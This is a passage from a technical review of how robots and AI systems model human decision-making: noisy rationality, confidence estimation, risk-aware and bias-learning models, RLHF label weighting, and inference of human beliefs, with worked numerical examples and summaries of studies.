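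This gives about 125 forecasts a second for one person. It is about 29 times faster than a compiled version of the program on an ordinary processor. Lu and colleagues report a speed-up of 300 times, relative to an unoptimised version on the same processor. The speed-up matters because a robot and a pedestrian approaching each other at normal speeds get 24 centimetres closer during a forecast that takes a tenth of a second.

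The first experiment tested the system on a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room among up to five people, who walked between goals unknown to the robot. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. In a second experiment, with two people and a faster planner, the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

Together, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free floor, which made the robot too cautious to move well. Lu and colleagues therefore removed fast movements from the forecast for anyone standing still. This frees space but leaves the robot unprepared for someone who sets off suddenly, until the camera registers the movement. The researchers also reset the probabilities of goals and β whenever a person leaves a goal, which is a more targeted form of drift.

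Lu and colleagues' robot has weaker protection than the 2018 drone. Its planner adds a heavy penalty when the chance of a collision at any moment reaches 10%, ten times the drone's threshold, and makes no allowance for the worst tracking error. They saw near-misses, which they attribute to inaccurate tracking and mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and they suggest adding methods such as FaSTrack. A tracking margin would help with errors in the robot's own movement, but it would not correct a wrong forecast of the person's movement. Lu and colleagues also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, a reaction the model does not represent.

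### Relying less on the forecast

Another way to deal with an unreliable model is to use less of what it predicts. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) aims for forecasts that stay safe when the model or the prior is wrong. As Bajcsy explains it, the robot uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions and treats all the others as possible, regardless of their relative probabilities. It then avoids everywhere those actions could take the person.

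In the example with the known door, a robot that is sure of β = 10 would rule out a step north. After losing confidence, it would give each direction a probability of about 25%, so it would have to allow for a steady walk north. This avoids assuming that an unpredictable person stays near where she is, but the robot has to keep clear of a larger area. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar fallback for cars. When another driver's behaviour no longer fits the model, the robot car plans for the full range of what that driver could do.

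A robot can also measure how wrong its predictions tend to be. In conformal prediction, an analyst compares earlier forecasts with what people then did, finds a distance that covers, say, 90% of the errors, and uses it as a safety margin. The margin depends on observed errors rather than the model's own probabilities, but it is reliable only if new situations resemble the measured ones. A robot's own movements can break this condition by changing how people walk. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating how people would respond to each planned route and measuring the errors again. Its results also come from simulated crowds, so the margin still depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

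### What low confidence cannot explain

The robot's confidence in its model falls only after the person does something unexpected, so the robot flies or drives on a wrong forecast until then. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) developed a way to calculate how long a robot could take to learn something about a person. In a bookstore example, Bajcsy gives the shortest time in which a robot could discover that someone is not following its model as 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person starts. At 1 metre per second, the person would walk 0.9 to 2.7 metres in that time.

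The robot cannot tell from a drop in confidence what caused it. If the woman on her way to the door steps north, she may be walking round a spill, going to a shelf that is not on the robot's list of goals, or making way for the robot. Or the camera may have briefly misjudged her position. All four causes can produce the same low β and the same forecast, in which she is about equally likely to go in any direction.

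Keeping clear of her is sensible at first, but the right response soon depends on the cause. If there was a spill, the robot's confidence returns once she has passed it, and the robot can continue. If she is going to the shelf, every further step north looks like another mistake, and a robot that waits for its confidence to return may wait until she gets there. The same problem arose on the last part of the three-goal walks in the 2018 test, where the drone's model treated people's movement as irrational although they were walking back to their starting point.

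High confidence can also mislead. When the robot's list contained both the door and the desk, one step north gave the desk a probability of 0.84 and left β = 10 more likely than before. If she was stepping round a spill on her way to the door, the robot has become more confident in its model for the wrong reason, and it cannot detect the mistake from β until she turns back.

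## Choosing another model when errors are systematic

A low β widens the drone's forecast, but in a noisily rational model the best action is always at least as likely as any other, even at β = 0. If most people take the worse of two options, re-estimating β will not correct the model's predictions.

An analyst can also check two other predictions of the formula. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options 20% of the time when the mistake loses her one point, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the better option. Doubling the loss should square these odds, to 16 to 1, and tripling it should cube them, to 64 to 1. Her error rate should fall to about 6% and then to 1.5%. If it stays at 20%, something other than noise is probably causing the errors. Her errors should also be independent of one another. Someone who errs 20% of the time has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of making the same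 mistake on five given days, so a person who makes it on all five days every week has probably formed a habit.

These checks require the analyst to know what the person wants. A woman who takes the longer way to work every day may like the bakery on that route, in which case she is making no mistake. People who ignore evidence or hold false beliefs can also produce such patterns, and those problems have their own remedies.

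### Counting similar options together

Sometimes people choose sensibly and the errors come from the model's list of options. Suppose a person can reach her goal by passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two paths are equally good. The Boltzmann formula gives each path a probability of 1/2. If a designer adds an equally good path on the right, a few centimetres from the first, the predicted chance that she goes left falls to 1/3, although her decision has not changed. This problem is common in robotics because open floor allows many slightly different paths and a narrow gap allows few.

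Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections). It divides each path's weight by a measure of how many paths resemble it:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, path′),

where R is the path's total reward, with β absorbed into it, and s is the similarity between two paths. The sum covers every path, including the path itself. If the two paths on the right have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the path on the left, each gets half the usual weight, and the probability of going left returns to 1/2. If their similarity is only 0.5, it is 0.43. Similarity depends on how far apart the paths are in features such as length or distance from the obstacle.

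In an online study, one group of participants chose between a path on each side of an obstacle and a poor path through it, included to catch inattentive participants. Of this group, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. In fact, 15 people (41%) went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the 41% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the extra paths may still have had a modest effect.

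The correction also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. The Boltzmann formula spreads probability over all similar paths, so the robot learns too little from a demonstrated path with many near-copies and too much from one with few. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from people who followed each model, and inference worked better when the robot assumed the model that the simulated people followed. LESS therefore improves inference only to the extent that real people behave as it predicts.

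In another study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The software could not list every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers from one sample to the next when the samples contained 100 paths or fewer, but this advantage disappeared at 300. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent than LESS. They could not measure accuracy because they did not know the participants' true rewards.

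LESS needs no extra data from people. Its main drawback is that a designer has to choose the features that determine which paths count as similar. The software also has to compare every pair of sampled paths, about half a million comparisons for a thousand paths.

### Choices under risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. A noisily rational builder would choose the unstable tower at least half the time, whatever the value of β. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

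The risk-aware model of Kwon and colleagues uses cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. It raises gains to a power between 0 and 1, so each extra point adds less than the one before. It treats losses the same way, then multiplies them by a factor that is above 1 for people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Like the original theory, it also overweights small probabilities. The Boltzmann formula then uses these perceived values instead of the real ones. People still choose noisily in this model, but they can favour the worse option.

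Suppose a builder's perceived value is the number of points raised to the power 0.8. The stable tower has a perceived value of 11.0. The unstable one has a perceived value of 41.4 if it stands, but its chance of standing is 20%, which reduces the value to 8.3, so she prefers the stable tower. Overweighting the small chance of success makes the unstable tower more attractive. If a 20% chance feels like 25%, its value rises to 10.3, but she still prefers the stable tower.

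Raising the stakes would help an analyst tell this bias from noise. If every reward were ten times as large, the expected gain from choosing the unstable tower would grow from 1 point to 10, and a noisily rational builder would choose it more often. For the risk-averse builder, the perceived advantage of the stable tower would grow from 2.7 to 17.1, so she would mistakenly choose the stable tower more often. Kwon and colleagues did not run this test, but they found that people chose the better option in 93% of trials when the expected rewards were far apart, which suggests that the risk-aware model matters most when the expected rewards are close.

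In another experiment, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the better choice and most people chose it. When the chance was 5%, accelerating cost only $25 on average and was the better choice, but most people still stopped. Both models could explain the first result, but only the risk-aware model could explain the second, by attributing the choice to drivers overestimating both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. Some drivers may instead have thought that running a red light is dangerous or wrong, but a model that counts only money has to treat that preference as a misperception of risk.

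The better fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters to the noisy-rationality model's one, and in the online version of the cup study Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the choices used to fit them. The laboratory study is a stronger test. Ten people built towers with a robot that used each model in turn. With the noisy-rationality model, the robot expected participants to build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, participants finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled less far. The study used one small task in which the two models made opposite predictions, so it does not show how often the difference would matter elsewhere.

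To use the model, a robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces and observe enough of her choices to fit the extra parameters. The main studies covered only single decisions, while a walk or a drive involves a long series of them.

### Errors that repeat

The noisy-rationality model treats every choice as an independent draw. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who has three routes to work and takes a longer one four days in a row. If the observer knows the person's reward function, the Boltzmann formula still predicts the shortest route for the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

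Their model applies the formula to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and the chance that a person has a particular policy is

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy)),

where J is the total reward the policy can be expected to earn. The person follows the same policy throughout, so each action is evidence about the next one.

In a simplified case, she has two routes and three possible policies: always take the short route, always take the long route, or toss a coin each morning. If β × J is 0, −2 and −1 respectively, the probabilities of the policies are 67%, 9% and 24%, and the chance that she takes the long route on the first day is 21%. The table compares the forecasts as she keeps taking the long route.

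| Days on the long route so far | Chance of the long route tomorrow, noisy choices | Chance of the long route tomorrow, noisy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 21% | 71% |
| 4 | 21% | 93% |

Re-estimating β instead would lower it towards 0 as she kept taking the long route. The predicted probability of her taking that route would rise towards 50% but never exceed it.

The difference also matters for inferring what she wants. Four long walks in a row have a probability of about 0.2% if each choice is independent and about 10% under the policy model. An observer who assumes independent choices will be much quicker to conclude that she likes the long route. The policy model allows that she may have made one poor choice and stuck to it.

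A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training rewards both high-scoring policies and variety among them. They generated 50,000 policies, simulated an episode with each, and trained a second network on these episodes to predict a player's next action from earlier ones.

They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The policy model needed no human data in advance because the game's goal is known. It adapted to each player within an episode of about three minutes, and predicted players' actions nearly as well as a network trained on other people's recorded games. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing.

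Part of this gap arises because most of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing, and a model can score well by predicting it. Laidlaw and Dragan found that a version with no information about the game's goal also seemed to predict well until they excluded these actions. After they did, the Boltzmann model improved relative to chance, but the policy model still predicted better.

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the model to train artificial teammates. In all three kitchen layouts, these worked better than teammates trained on the Boltzmann model. Their partner was a network that imitated human players, however, so the experiment does not show how well they would work with people. Teammates that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. This is surprising, since learning from earlier actions is the model's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan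 suggest that training with memory may be harder.

The model's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. Laidlaw and Dragan's settings imply about 50 million steps of simulated play for each layout, or nearly three months of the game in real time. The model also assumes that people are close to optimal overall and that the observer knows the reward function or can learn it elsewhere. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward inference, but they left testing this to future work.

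### Learning the bias from data

An observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from a rational person. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole regardless of the rewards near it, so her behaviour does not show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

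However, the observer has to know which bias is present. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumes that he gives too much weight to short-term rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night.

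Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, with a map and a set of rewards as input and the person's actions as output. They could then infer the rewards by holding the network fixed and adjusting them until its actions matched the person's.

This cannot work without further assumptions, because different combinations of bias and reward can explain the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also assumed that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person is close to optimal and initialised the network as a near-optimal planner.

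They tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. Six kinds of simulated person were either optimal or biased, for example by looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance that a move would succeed. Another six had the same tendencies but also chose noisily. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came from tasks where the observer knew the rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

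| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learned bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned bias, person assumed close to optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

The learned models were the most dependable, since neither did badly in either group. But for people without noise, they were no better than a network that assumed optimal choices, and an exact planning algorithm beat them all. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network as an approximate planner outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for people without noise, but for those with noise, the exact planner earned only about half of the maximum and the learned models did much better.

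The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. When the network started from random settings, the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum. Yet this version was better than any other at predicting what the simulated people would do when the walls moved. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

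A robot is unlikely to collect 8,000 demonstrations from one person, and pooling demonstrations from many people would mean assuming they all share the same bias. Shah and colleagues worked only with simulated people, and they expected better planning networks to make the approach more practical.

### Varying beta from one judgement to the next

A smaller change is to keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state, so the model can represent a person who is reliable in some situations and erratic in others. It still cannot represent a situation in which most people choose the worse option.

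*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β from one comparison to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

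RLHF usually applies the Boltzmann formula to each comparison with the same β. If three out of four people choose an answer that reflects a cognitive bias, the reward model learns to prefer that answer, and changing a fixed β does not alter which answer has the majority. Horter and colleagues instead ask another language model, the judge, to estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. They then set

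β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95 and counts almost in full, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05 and has almost no influence.

The experiment used test questions covering 29 cognitive biases, and each question had one biased and one unbiased answer. Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. Before training on these labels, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while training with a varying β raised it to 67.6%. When five out of six labels favoured the biased answer, the figure with a varying β fell to 53.5%.

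This success comes mostly from the judge. After a correction based on 20 labelled examples of each bias, it identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85%, training with a varying β raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

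The judge also has to assess the chosen answer, not just the situation. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, Horter and colleagues made β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The model chose the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β, because this version discounts good and bad judgements about the same question equally. With a version that scored only the answers, the model chose the unbiased answer 54.6% of the time.

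The biased labels were simulated, and every question had a known unbiased answer. With real annotators, a judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias and discount it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

People can also attend to one part of a task and neglect another. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from her laptop but forget about its distance from herself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, where 0 means the person ignored the feature. The robot treats what it learned about neglected features as unreliable, asks her to compare paths that differ in those features, and tells her what to look for. In simulations with few questions, discarding the unreliable information improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method.

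### Matching the model to the data

To choose a model for inferring what a person wants, an analyst needs some tasks in which the person's goal is known. The grid-world results show that good predictions of new choices are not enough.

| Symptom in the data | Model to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People choose an option with few near-copies more often than predicted | LESS | Features that define similarity |
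| Most people take a safe option with a lower expected reward, and higher stakes do not change this | Risk-aware model | The rewards and probabilities people face, and enough choices to fit six parameters |
| One person keeps making the same mistake in the same place | Boltzmann Policy Distribution | A known reward function, a simulator and a lot of computing |
| Errors lean one way across many similar tasks, for an unknown reason | Learned bias | Thousands of demonstrations, and either some known rewards or near-optimal people |
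| Many comparisons favour answers that reflect a recognisable bias | A separate β for each comparison | A judge that can detect the bias |
| A person handles some features carefully and others carelessly | A separate β for each feature | A list of possible features, and further questions to the person |

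## Inferring what the person believes

Most of the models so far calculate Q-values from the robot's own map, which can mislead the robot if the person's beliefs differ from the map. The robot can avoid this by inferring the person's goal and beliefs together.

### Weighing goals and beliefs together

Suppose a woman in an office gets up for either coffee (prior probability 0.7) or the printer (0.3). Corridor A leads to the printer and a broken coffee machine, and corridor B leads to a working coffee machine. People take the corridor they believe is best for their goal 90% of the time. The robot sees her enter corridor A.

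If the robot assumes she knows about the fault, it expects her to enter A with probability 0.1 for coffee and 0.9 for the printer. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.07 and 0.27, so the probability of coffee falls to 0.21.

Now suppose that half the people in the office don't know about the fault and would use the machine in A if they wanted coffee. The robot works out what a person with each combination of goal and belief would do, then applies Bayes' rule to the combinations.

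| Goal | Knows about the fault | Prior | Probability of entering A | Probability after she enters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Yes | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Coffee | No | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Printer | Yes | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.218 |
| Printer | No | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.218 |

The probability of coffee is now 0.56, and most of it comes from the case in which she doesn't know about the fault. The robot should therefore tell her, which it would have no reason to do if it assumed she knew. If the message saves her 60 seconds when she needs it and wastes 5 seconds when she doesn't, it saves about 28 seconds on average. Even if only one person in ten didn't know, it would still save about 5 seconds.

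The result depends on how many people the robot assumes are uninformed. If it assumes 10% are, the probability that the person's goal is coffee is 0.32. If it assumes everyone is, the probability stays at 0.70, because people with either goal would then enter A equally often.

The robot can better estimate her beliefs from what she has seen. If she has just walked past a notice about the fault, the robot might put the chance that she doesn't know about it at 5%, which would make the probability that she wants coffee 0.27. The robot can also learn from what she does next. Suppose she reaches the broken machine and turns back, as 90% of people who want coffee and 10% of people going to the printer would. If half of the office doesn't know about the fault, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.92, but by then she has already made the wasted trip.

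*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for this calculation. If the observer can see the state of the world, it reduces to

P(g, b₀, …, b_T | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀ | s₀) × Π P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) × P(b_t | s_t),

where g is the goal, and b_t and s_t are the person's belief and the true state after step t. The product runs over all the steps. At each one, the first factor is the probability of her action given her goal and what she believed beforehand, and the second is the probability of her new belief given the new state. A person with a memory needs a slightly richer model, in which her new belief also depends on her old one.

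### The food-truck experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (*Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2011) proposed that people attribute beliefs and desires to one another jointly. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, 2017) tested this with animations of a hungry student. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. From his office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

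Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot. That truck never appears in the animation, so a model limited to the trucks present cannot explain the trip. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best.

The less likely he thinks he is to find the Mexican truck, the more he must prefer it for the trip to make sense. Suppose walking round the building reduces his enjoyment by 2 points. The trip is worth making if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by the extra enjoyment it would give him over the Korean one, is more than 2. If he thinks the chance is 50%, he must prefer Mexican food by more than 4 points, but if he thinks it is 10%, he must prefer it by more than 20. One trip therefore doesn't show whether he has a strong preference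 or a strong belief, much as a doctor's single decision doesn't separate her beliefs from her losses.

Baker and colleagues model the student as solving a POMDP. He sees what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. The observer's model inverts this process. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in a range of scenarios. In the second, participants could not see the three food carts and inferred their locations from the path of someone who could. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that carts A and B might be closed.

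In one path, he sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to the north without checking the east. The north cart can't have been A, because he would have stayed if it was open and not come back if it was closed. If A were in the east, he would have gone on to check it. So A must be in the west and closed, with B in the north and C in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's inference. If a person walks round a spill that a robot's camera has missed, the robot could use the same reasoning to add the spill to its map.

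The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average judgements. One weakened version of the full model assumes that he already knows where everything is, and the other assumes that walking takes him no effort. The motion rule predicts judgements directly from the direction he moves.

| Model | His desires | His initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
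| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting judgements about desires, which supports inferring beliefs and desires together. The evidence from judgements about beliefs is less clear, because the motion rule predicted them about as well as the full model did. But Baker and colleagues had to fit the rule's weights to the data, ten in the first experiment and another 48 in the second. The rule's predictions in the first experiment also fell mostly into two clusters, and the full model generalised better to the second task.

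They also excluded five of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment from the analysis because no rational student would have behaved as the animated student did. The correlations therefore describe behaviour that fits the model's main assumption. Like the candy experiments, these studies test only how people interpret others, because the animated student has no real beliefs.

### False beliefs and temptation

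*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combined false beliefs with a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A person with this bias divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her now, so she prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

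Some people foresee such reversals and others don't. In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. The shorter route passes a donut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation. Or she may have wanted noodles, found the noodle shop on the longer route closed, and settled for the cafe.

The model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. The person's route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew the shop was closed. A single best estimate would not show how the inference about her preferences depends on her beliefs.

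Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path. Another 31 explained a path in which someone heads towards the cafe but ends up at a donut shop, although another donut shop is nearer. For each path, the model and the participants agreed on the three leading types of explanation and ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew which places were open, and they saw evidence from two earlier trips that she preferred the cafe. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. What observers assume a person knows can therefore change what they conclude about her self-control.

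In a third experiment, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without the bias infers that she prefers the donut shop. The full model put the probability that she prefers the cafe at 59%, because giving in to temptation could explain the two visits to the donut shop. Of 50 participants, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but the margin for 50 independent answers is about 14. The result is therefore weaker support than it appears, and is also compatible with an even split or a majority for the donut shop.

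### Mistaken ideas of how a system responds

A person can also know where everything is but misjudge what her actions will do. Suppose a powered wheelchair rolls half a metre after its user releases the joystick, but she expects it to stop at once. She releases the joystick at the table and ends up half a metre past it. An observer who assumes she understands the wheelchair will conclude that she wanted to stop past the table.

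Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for inferring such mistakes in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They assume that a person follows the Boltzmann formula, but with Q-values calculated from her own beliefs about how the system responds. They first watch her perform tasks with known goals and look for the beliefs that make her actions most likely. They can then use those beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks.

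Observing a person do a single known task is not enough to infer how she believes the system works. If she always tries to reach the same table, her actions would make sense if she believed that every movement of the joystick took her straight to it. Tasks with different goals rule out such explanations, because the same belief has to explain her actions in all of them. The researchers also tried considering only beliefs in which each action has an outcome that some real action could produce. This helped when the person's belief was close to reality, but not consistently when it was far from it.

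In one simulation, a person believed that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they set its acceleration. The method recovered her belief that the object had no inertia, though it used 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets. In another, a simulated person had mixed up the controls. Standard IRL failed to recover her rewards from her behaviour, but it succeeded once it used the beliefs the method had learned. Inferring the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked much less well than first learning the beliefs from known tasks.

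Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing a video game that required landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each person provided five demonstrations for each of nine landing sites. The players behaved as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The software used this slower model of the game to calculate where a player expected the spacecraft to go next, and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

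The improvement shows that the fitted model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model described the players' beliefs correctly. The assisted spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. As the researchers point out, people may also know how a system works but plan with a simplified version because the real system is too complicated.

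Neuroscientists face a related problem with animals, which cannot report their beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) addresses how to infer what a forager thinks from how it forages. For example, an animal that keeps returning to an empty food box may expect food to reappear sooner than it does.

### Correcting what the person perceives

If a robot knows how a person forms her beliefs, it can help her by changing the information she receives. In the office example, it only has to tell her that the machine is broken. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) studied cases in which a person has the information but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

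Their software estimates the true state and predicts what the person would believe after each thing it could show her. It then shows her whatever would bring her beliefs closest to its estimate. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The software doesn't need her current goal as an input, because more accurate beliefs should help with almost any goal. However, to learn how she forms beliefs, it needs data from earlier tasks in which she stated her goal.

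Twelve people each performed four tasks. The researchers knew in advance what limited the participants' perception in the first two tasks, but the software had to learn it in the other two.

| Task | Problem | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a handwritten digit | One row of pixels visible at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, compared with 71.7% for rows in random order |
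| Driving in a video game | Delayed images | Showed a prediction of the current image | Significantly higher scores |
| Finding the way through a grid | Some landmarks missing from the participants' map | Mentioned only landmarks they knew and could use | Reached the goal significantly faster |
| Landing a spacecraft | Participants may underestimate its tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Significantly less tilt |

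The grid task is the clearest test of belief inference because the researchers deliberately left certain landmarks off the participants' map. The software correctly learned that the participants ignored messages about those landmarks. It had to pool data from several people because one person's data were too noisy.

In the last two tasks, participants always practised without the trained software before using it, so some of the gain could come from practice. Reddy and colleagues argue against this explanation because performance improved sharply when the assistance began. If the software has the wrong model of the pilot, the exaggerated tilt indicator gives her a false reading and makes her beliefs less accurate. Telling someone that a coffee machine is broken is safer, because the message is true whatever they already believe.

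### People who are still learning what they want

The methods described so far assume that the person knows her own reward function, even if she is wrong about the world. But someone who has just joined the office may not yet know which machine's coffee she prefers. Her first few choices would then show what she is trying out rather than what she prefers.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer when a person is learning from the rewards she receives and the observer sees only her actions. They consider two assumptions about how she learns, which lead to very different guarantees.

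Under the weaker assumption, she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what she earned. Her total regret may keep growing, but her average regret per choice must shrink towards zero. The observer can then act almost as well as she does by copying her last choice. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than hers, because the observer makes the same choices one step later.

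But the observer may learn nothing about her other preferences. Suppose she always drinks coffee from machine A. She may like the coffee from every machine equally, or she may find the coffee from all the others undrinkable. Her regret is zero and her choices are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases by observing her choices. If machine A breaks down, a robot that has only copied her choices can't predict whether she would accept coffee from another machine.

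Under the stronger assumption, she follows the Boltzmann formula with her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true values fast enough. She then keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. The observer can therefore calculate the difference between two options' rewards by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies and dividing it by β.

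Suppose someone with β = 1 will eventually choose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The true difference in reward is log 2, or 0.69, between thrillers and comedies, and log 3, or 1.10, between comedies and documentaries. But for her first 20 evenings she doesn't know her tastes and chooses each kind of film equally often. The table gives the average result if the observer counts every evening.

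| Evenings observed | Thrillers minus comedies | Comedies minus documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| True difference | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The early evenings matter less as the observer collects more data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error also grows no faster than that, up to a logarithmic factor. The observer's average error per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. They prove a similar result for tasks with several states, in which errors count for less in states she rarely visits.

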